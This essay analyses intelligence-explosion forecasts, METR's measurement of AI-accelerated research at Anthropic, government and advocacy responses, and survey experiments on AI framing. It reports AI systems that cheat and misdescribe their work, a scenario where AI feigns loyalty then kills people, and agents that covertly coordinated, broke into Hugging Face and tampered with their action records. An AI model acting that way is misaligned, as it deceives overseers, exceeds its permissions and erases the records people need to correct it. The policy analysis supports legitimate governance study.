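A month later, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published the scenario AI 2027. By the autumn of that year, in their story, an American company's AI does nearly all of its research, a Chinese rival is only months behind, and staff find signs that the newest system is working against them. The story then splits into two endings:

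- In the race ending, a committee of executives and officials keeps using the system for fear of losing the lead. Its successors appear loyal until they no longer need people, and then they kill them.
- In the slowdown ending, the committee retreats to models whose reasoning people can read, and spends part of its lead on safety. Humanity survives, but a very small group holds enormous power.

AI ends up far beyond human ability in both endings, which differ because of a few months of delay. The story is therefore an argument for being able to slow an intelligence explosion partway through, which is impossible with a literal explosion. In November 2026 its publisher, the AI Futures Project, issued an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites. The "after all" is a concession, because the forecasters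 had moved their dates later in the meantime.

### The case in the September paper

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances "into months or less". The definition does not require growth to be infinite or to occur in a single machine. They concentrate on software because a company can use an improved program for further research almost immediately, whereas new chip factories take years to build.

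Chan and colleagues' evidence that AI is taking over this research comes largely from the companies. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of the approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed there with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In 2023, the best systems could finish research tasks that take experts seconds, and they now finish tasks that take experts hours or days. If the recent trend continues, they will manage projects of several months by mid-2028, though Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative. The researchers also report that AI systems still cheat, misdescribe their work and fail at some debugging that experienced researchers can do.

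Once AI matches expert researchers, a company could run many copies of it. OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher a working day. Dividing one by the other gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models. It also includes all the computing power that now serves OpenAI's customers, but even a small fraction of that would provide the equivalent of more researchers than the few thousand who do this work today.

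Whether this workforce would cause an explosion depends on whether r, the measure of research returns, exceeds 1. Estimates from the history of three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but they are very uncertain, and for two of the areas the plausible range extends below 1.

Chan and colleagues then calculate how fast progress would become if AI did all the research, r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way. Software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

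The calculation probably overstates how much additional researchers speed up progress. It implies that doubling the research workforce makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, yet Chan and colleagues expect additional researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the workforce only doubled the speed, with the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about two years. With r at 1.2 it would take about three years, and with r below 1 it would never happen. A government preparing for the shortest of these periods would have to start before it knew which one applied.

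Some of this uncertainty disappeared in the news. Olson (2026) first wrote in Axios' *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion, and only later that one was "far from certain".

### Where the process might stall

Chan and colleagues discuss the bottlenecks at length. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and one analysis they cite finds that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, though nobody yet knows whether they must. The supply of text on the internet will soon grow too slowly to sustain even the present pace. Models can train on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, but biology may need slow real-world experiments. Some research tasks may also resist automation, and one slow step can hold up all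 the others.

Training also takes time. The largest runs can last three months or more, while the calculation ends with a year's worth of progress every five weeks, so most of the gains would have to come from improving models between runs or making the runs much shorter. Chan and colleagues think both are possible but don't know how much either could help.

Other researchers object to the image of an explosion more than to the forecast. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that a series of changes may describe the future better than "a single transformative step change". One of them, Thore Graepel, also signed the September paper, so the two views are evidently compatible. If change comes in several steps that are far enough apart, governments can learn from the early ones.

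In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) keep the word "explosion" but reject the idea of one giant mind that improves itself. They expect intelligence to grow through many AI systems and people working together. OpenAI's break-out in July somewhat resembled this. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through an improvised message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. If intelligence does grow this way, testing one model at a time could miss the danger.

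### A measured doubling

The best measurement so far came five weeks after the warning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data, staff surveys and about fifteen interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

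The table converts such figures into the time that two years of progress at the earlier pace would take.

| Speed of progress | Time for two years of earlier progress |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times (METR, counting all developers' models) | 17 months |
| 1.9 times (METR, main estimate for Anthropic) | 13 months |
| 2.8 times (METR, upper end of the interval) | 9 months |
| 10 times (the September calculation) | 10 weeks |

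A doubling is a large change, but most people would not call it an explosion. The upper estimate would squeeze two years into nine months, which literally fits the phrase "years into months". The definition contains no number, and Chan and colleagues admit it is hard to make precise.

A single estimate of speed also cannot show whether the speed will keep rising. AI might have given researchers a large one-off boost, or each improvement in AI might have begun to speed up the next. A series of measurements in which each doubling came sooner than the last would be evidence for the second possibility. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. This is some evidence against an early stall. But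 the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and many benchmark tasks have clear answers, unlike much real research.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The company said that publishing it could help other developers speed up. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), carried by Scripps News, opened by reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year before. The opening didn't mention that this figure was restricted to well-specified tasks.

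Anthropic first wrote in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On November 10 it amended the document to say that it had met the threshold, based on expectation and not observation. METR was less sure than Anthropic that earlier models had fallen short. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

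Acting on expectation makes sense if an explosion is possible, since it might be too late to prepare once anyone could observe one. But an outsider can audit a measurement much more easily than an expectation. Anthropic also had mixed incentives. The announcement invited stricter scrutiny, but a company about to sell shares could benefit from telling investors that its progress is accelerating.

### Which proposals need an explosion?

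Chan and colleagues ask governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies, develop ways to steer and limit an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. Some of their proposals make sense only if progress becomes very fast, but others would be useful at any speed.

| Proposal | If progress accelerates sharply | If progress stays gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report how much research AI does, how fast it improves and what goes wrong | May give the first outside sign, because companies use new systems internally first | Still shows how quickly society must adapt |
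| Independent auditors work inside the companies | Occasional inspections would come too late | Useful, as in nuclear plants and banks |
| A limit on how much capability may rise in a given period | Leaves time for safety work | Has little effect, because progress stays below the limit |
| The power to pause particular research work in data centres | May be the only way to intervene in time | Seldom needed |
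| Certain tests take place on isolated computers | Contains systems that try to escape | Equally useful, since the need depends on what a system can do |
| Tools to verify international agreements | Let rivals slow down together | Useful for any AI treaty, but less urgent |
| Emergency plans for job losses, conflict or loss of control | Officials would have no time to write them later | Useful, as for floods and epidemics |
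| Defences against biological attacks, and AI tools that help citizens contest abuses | Urgent, because they take years to build | Equally useful |

Only the limit on capability and, to a lesser extent, the power to pause work depend heavily on an explosion. For most of the other measures, speed affects how soon they are needed more than what they should be. For the auditors, for example, Chan and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at power plants even though a reactor changes very little from one year to the next. The measure in the last row would fit easily into Narayanan and Kapoor's programme of resilience, and it also resembles the remedies for gradual disempowerment.

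The summary on GovAI's website calls the limit on capability a "speed limit". Such a limit would need a reliable way to measure speed, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for a single company shows how far away that is. A company near the top of that range might break a legal limit under one method of analysis and comply under another. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favoured one.

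The researchers want to "steer and constrain" an explosion and to "pace" research, verbs that usually apply to vehicles or runners. They never ask for a ban on automated research, so their remedies suit Turing's pile, with its control rods, much better than a bomb. The explosion metaphor mainly supports their demand to prepare in advance, and they end by warning that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close".

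Two other American reports gave similar advice without assuming an explosion. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 473* that the think tank RAND recommended that the United States keep its options open because nobody knows how takeoff will go. IFP, a think tank that studies innovation policy, examined the case for the slowdown tools that AI companies' employees had requested in July and found good evidence that AI research is becoming automated, but much less evidence about how far this would accelerate progress or how dangerous that would be. It therefore recommended disclosure rules, whistleblower protection and at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, which now receives about $10 million.

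### The leaders' call

A week before the September paper, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had issued their own appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Finland and Norway organised it, and the signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. The United States, China and Britain were not among them. The leaders made three requests:

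1. Companies should accept compulsory tests before deployment, by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents.
3. Members of the United Nations should consider a new international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

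The text warns that development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks" and refers to the summer's break-ins, but it doesn't mention an explosion, a race or self-improvement. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, led the effort with Finland's president. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he remarked that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products. That comparison treats AI companies as makers of dangerous goods, which leads directly to product tests and inspections.

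The explosion threat model would change one of these requests, the requirement for tests before deployment. In that model, the danger begins when AI starts to do research inside a company, possibly months before the public can use the system. Tests before a public release would then come too late. Chan and colleagues suggest evaluating systems before companies use them internally. If "deployment" in the leaders' text means release to customers, the requirement would not cover the case that the 22 researchers fear most.

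The following day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday of that week, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic took the opposite side and asked the UN Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

### A demand to stop the loop

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, wanted more than tests. Its president, Aguirre, asked every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, shut unsafe companies out of its market and halt the development of recursive self-improvement. Four days later, in *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) made a milder version of the last demand, asking companies to limit self-improvement until research had made it safe. He also called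 for hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

This demand fits the explosion metaphor more closely than the six-month pause proposed in 2023, because it targets the feedback loop rather than all large training runs. It also has no fixed end date.

It is harder to say what companies would have to stop doing, because AI has taken on more of Anthropic's research month by month, with no obvious ignition point. A complete ban on automating AI research would forbid programming tools that engineers use every day, so a workable law would have to choose a level of automation. Lorica points out that regulators still need to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

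In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) combined the metaphors of an explosion and a race by presenting self-improvement as the goal companies are racing towards. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accused Anthropic of warning the public about extinction while telling investors that the same technology was its "competitive advantage". The statement that Tegmark and others signed also attacks Anthropic's political influence, so signing it does not show that someone expects an intelligence explosion.

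### Burnham's tipping point

On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a committee of MPs about AI that builds better AI without people. "We're at the tipping point", he told them, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gave a more cautious version, in which he said the world was "approaching" one. Burnham wanted nations to draw that line around one principle, that humans must always keep control of AI.

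Both images suggest drastic action. Past a tipping point, a process carries on by itself and may be impossible to reverse, so people must act before it. A line in the sand is a limit that nobody may cross without consequences. Burnham's proposals were milder. He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
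- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Nothing in the list would pause research, limit its speed or forbid self-improvement, and Burnham announced no penalty for companies that crossed the line. His domestic measures were more concrete. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the government has put another £500 million into cyber defences, testing advanced models, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Someone who expected AI to develop as slowly as electricity could support nearly all of that spending.

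Burnham's evidence came from technical advisers and the companies. He had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. The institute believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but was not certain. Such advice supports early preparation, but it does not show whether there is a tipping point or where it lies.

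The compact's timetable fits the explosion metaphor least. Burnham hopes that leaders will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027. If Anthropic keeps up the pace that METR estimated, its models will by then have made further progress that would have taken almost two years at the earlier rate. If the AI Futures Project is right, the explosion will have happened in the same year.

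## Experiments on how AI is described

By late 2026 heads of government were hearing warnings of an intelligence explosion, but speeches cannot show whether that phrase persuades people better than a less dramatic one. A few experiments have tested descriptions of AI directly, but most compared arguments, whole articles or styles of writing, so they provide only indirect evidence about metaphors.

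### An arms race in every version

The experiment closest to AI policy concerns the rivalry between the United States and China. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. All of them read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the two countries were spending billions of dollars on powerful systems. About a quarter read nothing more. Each of the others also read one of three messages:

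- Nationalist: the United States should invest much more to stay ahead. A leaked memo by a senior official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- War risk: the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not control, with catastrophic results. Elon Musk thought that competition over AI was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- Common humanity: this message repeated the same warning word for word, but replaced Musk with the physicist Stephen Hawking. Hawking feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but also thought researchers could create AI "for the good of the world".

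Everyone then rated two policies from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and the other was to work hard to cooperate with China. The averages below exclude people who answered "I don't know".

| Message | People | Agreed with investing | Average score for investing | Agreed with cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49% | 0.62 | 49% |
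| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 0.54 | 46% |
| War risk | 493 | 46% | 0.43 | 50% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 0.61 | 51% |

Only the war-risk message had a statistically significant effect, and only on support for investing. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement by 27% but do not give the unit. The share who agreed fell by only about three points, so the figure cannot be in percentage points. It may be a proportional fall in the average score, which is about 31% when calculated from the published answers. The effect was about 0.16 standard deviations, which is small. Many people became less keen without changing sides. Strong agreement fell from 23% to 18%, while disagreement rose from 14% to 20%.

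It is also unclear what caused the effect. People who read the same warning with Hawking's words scored almost the same as people who read no message, so the warning alone was not enough. Musk's talk of a world war may have caused the effect, or the result may have been chance. With three messages and two policies, there were six comparisons, so even if no message had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison looked significant.

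The experiment did not test the arms race metaphor, because every participant read it, including those who received no message, and both policy questions repeated it. To measure its effect, Zhang and Dafoe would have needed a group that read about the same spending without the words "arms race".

Elsewhere in the survey, the researchers did vary the name of the technology, asking some people whether AI required careful management, others whether robots did, and a third group about both. Overall, 82% agreed, and the wording made no detectable difference.

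### From one sentence to a whole article

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested two frames common in news about technology. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI. One group also read a "social progress" sentence, which suggested that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. A second group read a "Pandora's box" sentence, which suggested that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither. This experiment did not test a metaphor either, because "Pandora's box" was the researchers' name for the frame and participants never saw the phrase.

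Support for developing and funding AI, and for not banning it, averaged 2.59 out of 4 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. People who read neither sentence averaged 2.50, which did not differ significantly from either group. But with about 480 people in each group, the experiment had at most one chance in three of detecting a true effect of 0.1. People who read both sentences averaged 2.55, close to the average for those who read neither.

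The researchers also showed some people pictures of household assistants, friendly robots or murderous machines from films. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they mattered in combination with the sentences. Support was highest (2.70) when the hopeful sentence appeared with pictures of Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) when the frightening one appeared with pictures of villains from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. This gap of about half a standard deviation probably exaggerates the effect, because it compares the two most extreme of 16 small groups.

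A survey experiment from May 2024 used much longer texts. About 1,700 Americans read a mock news article of just over 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, and 1,330 others read only a definition. The articles covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care, policing and schools. The table shows how far each article moved the average answer on a seven-point scale.

| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
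|---|---|---|
| Will AI have good effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation of AI? | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No significant change | +0.31 |

The published results do not allow an exact conversion to Cohen's d. If the standard deviation was about 1.7 points, which is plausible for such a scale, the risks article reduced support for developing AI by about 0.4 standard deviations and increased support for regulation by about 0.12. The first effect is much larger than the effect of a single sentence, while the second is close to the average for political metaphors. Readers who came to see AI as harmful did not increase their support for regulation by as much.

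The study has two possible problems. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but applied no such test to people who had no article to read, so the groups may have differed in patience or interest. The paper also reports identical pairs of figures for support for development and for a question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, which may be a copying error.

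The articles also gave people different information. Someone who reads that schools may replace teaching with screen time learns of a possible harm and could reasonably change their mind, however the article was worded. The experiment shows more broadly that the choice of subject matter affects opinion, but it does not isolate the effect of metaphors.

### Extinction stories and present harms

Critics of the 2023 extinction statement said it distracted people from harms that AI was already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim by exposing people to stories about existential risk. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI as human, the stories made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms.

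This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that worry about one danger crowds out worry about another in a person's mind. But we can infer little from it about institutions. A person can take on a new worry without giving up an old one, but a legislature that spends a month on extinction has one less month for biased hiring software, and a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both. According to the review, the effects on public agendas, funding and regulators' attention remain an open question.

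### Describing AI as human

In Nguyen's sample of Guardian articles, nearly all the metaphors for AI itself presented it as human. Critics often object that such language may lead readers to overestimate what AI can do or to blame machines for companies' decisions. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it has these effects.

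The researchers took three published articles about language models and three about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products, and rewrote each set in two versions with the same content. In one version they wrote that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Between January and May 2026, 718 Americans each read seven or eight pages in one version. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety tests work and whether AI is good for society.

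The human-like wording had little or no effect. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit with there being an effect and with there being none. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the results favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. The evidence was less firm for language models alone, with five measures inconclusive and one weakly suggesting an effect. An experiment of this size could miss a very small effect, or one that builds up over years of reading.

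A further 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of articles on catastrophic risks, which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons and described the clock as "ticking". Afterwards, they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety tests. The first result is more convincing because the researchers asked the same question before and after. For safety tests, they asked different questions each time, in a fixed order, so the change in questions may explain some of the difference. For both results, they compared readers' answers with their own earlier answers, not with those of a group that had read something else. Surprisingly, the results were inconclusive on whether readers became more worried about people losing control of AI, although this is a central worry in arguments about catastrophe.

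Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's substance may matter more than its style. The 2024 article experiment also suggests this, since a few hundred words of new claims changed opinions much more than the wording changes did.

### What polls about racing with China ask

Polls can appear to show that Americans want to win an AI race or that they want to stay out of one. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 people conducted that spring. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more. The researchers called this "a resounding yes" to their question of whether the public shared the government's view of AI as a contest that America must win.

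A year earlier, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution in AI development, had asked 1,040 Americans to choose between two approaches. One was to move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The other was a "careful controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred the careful approach.

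| Survey | What people had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 (no extra message) | Whether to invest more in military AI, even if this worsens the arms race | 49% agreed |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 (no extra message) | Whether to cooperate with China, even if this costs some American advantages | 49% agreed |
| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | A careful approach, or the fastest possible one | 75% in each party chose the careful one |
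| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | Use America's lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, or build it quickly to gain a decisive advantage over China | 50% chose the first and 23% the second |
| RAND, 2025 | How important American leadership is | 72% answered 6 or more out of 10 |

The results are compatible because RAND's question mentioned no downside to leading, so a person could rate leadership a 10 and still want strict safety tests. If the same people had answered both polls in these proportions, at least 47% would have both valued American leadership and preferred the careful approach. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, people who supported military investment were almost exactly as likely as others to support cooperation with China.

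The AI Policy Institute forced people to choose, which is more useful to a government that has to decide. But it described one option as careful and controlled and linked it to stopping terrorists, so few people would choose the opposite. A fairer test would give a random half of the sample a fast option with its own appeal, such as keeping China from setting the rules for AI.

RAND also found that people who knew more about AI attached more importance to American leadership in AI, but were no more or less worried about China leading. It concluded that the worry came from views about China in general. If so, a politician who speaks of a race with China may be drawing on an existing attitude that has little to do with AI.

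### People's own metaphors

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" instead of showing them metaphors chosen by an experimenter. They collected 11,790 usable answers in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, sorted them by meaning with software, and then grouped them by hand into 20 common metaphors. These included a tool, a brain, a god, a thief and a synthesiser of existing material, such as a chef combining ingredients.

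Over the period, the answers became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer, as measured by language software. The metaphors, together with how human, warm and competent they made AI seem, accounted for 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% in their willingness to use it. People who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less.

The study did not assign metaphors at random, so people's attitudes to AI may have shaped the metaphors they chose. An illustrator who has lost work to image generators, for example, may distrust AI first and call it a thief afterwards. The experiment by Hou and colleagues gives some support to this explanation, since reading human-like descriptions of AI barely changed anyone's views. People may also have begun to describe AI as warmer and more human because they had started to talk to chatbots.

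Cheng and colleagues asked respondents for the best metaphor for how AI works. Even respondents with firm opinions about how fast AI is improving had little reason to mention them, so the answers cannot show how many Americans think of AI progress as an explosion, a race or a slow climb.

### A test of explosion against gradual wording

No published experiment appears to have compared explosive and gradual metaphors for AI progress. A few have come close:

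- Zhang and Dafoe asked whether AI would create more jobs than it eliminated, and told different groups to consider the next 10, 20 or 50 years. The answers did not differ significantly.
- In another experiment, people saw more risk in AI, but no more benefit, when they read that its effects would come in the near future and not the distant one.
- In a pilot with 42 members of an online chat group, about half first imagined that a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly and that advisers wanted an immediate military strike. They then gave estimates 5 to 9 percentage points higher than the others for the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. The sample was tiny, and nobody read about gradual progress.

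FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) offers a better model. Its first survey experiment split 1,557 Americans into seven groups of about 220. Participants read a plain definition of AI, a text in which AI "amplifies" bias, a text in which AI shreds data and tapes it back together, or nothing. They then rated eight policies, such as compulsory audits and a new federal department for AI. The plain definitions help separate the effect of a metaphor from the effect of reading anything about AI. However, the metaphorical texts also explained how bias arises, which the definitions did not. With groups this size, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.27 standard deviations or more.

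A test of explosive wording needs to separate the effect of the metaphor from that of the forecast it implies. If readers of "explosion" support a pause, they may be responding to the image or just to the claim that AI will soon improve much faster. Researchers could distinguish these two effects by dividing readers into five groups. Everyone would read the same short report, which says that AI systems now do part of the research that leads to better AI systems. Four groups would also read a sentence at the start, where a metaphor had the most effect in the crime experiments.

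| Group | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Neutral | None |
| Fast, plain | AI may soon improve many times faster than it does today. |
| Fast, metaphor | AI may soon explode. |
| Gradual, plain | AI will probably keep improving at about today's pace. |
| Gradual, metaphor | AI will probably continue its long, slow climb. |

The researchers should first test the sentences on a separate sample, because some readers might think "AI may soon explode" refers to AI's popularity, and others might infer faster growth from the plain sentence than from the metaphor. They should also check how vivid each sentence is. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports that vivid stories may be an effective way to convey AI risk, so an explosion metaphor could have a stronger effect than a gradual one because it is more vivid, rather than because it implies faster growth.

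The main outcome should be support for a policy that makes sense mostly if AI progress is about to accelerate, such as giving the government power to pause AI research in data centres. The researchers should also measure support for a policy that is useful at any speed, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents. If the explosion metaphor leads people to a particular threat model, it should increase support for the pause more than for incident reporting. If support for both rises equally, the metaphor has probably just made people more alarmed. The researchers should then ask how fast people expect AI to improve, to see whether the sentence changed that belief as intended.

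The sample would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level requires about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² people per group. For a d of 0.1, that is about 1,570 people per group, or 7,850 in all. The FrameWorks Institute surveyed almost exactly that many people across its three experiments, so a single organisation could afford a sample of this size.

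The figure of 1,570 people per group assumes that the researchers name one main comparison in advance, which should be the explosion metaphor against the plain forecast of fast progress. If they gave equal weight to four comparisons, a strict correction for the added risk of false positives would raise the number to about 2,230. With 1,570 per group, the margin of error would be about 0.07 standard deviations either way, so a result of no difference would rule out an effect as large as the average in the 2019 meta-analysis.
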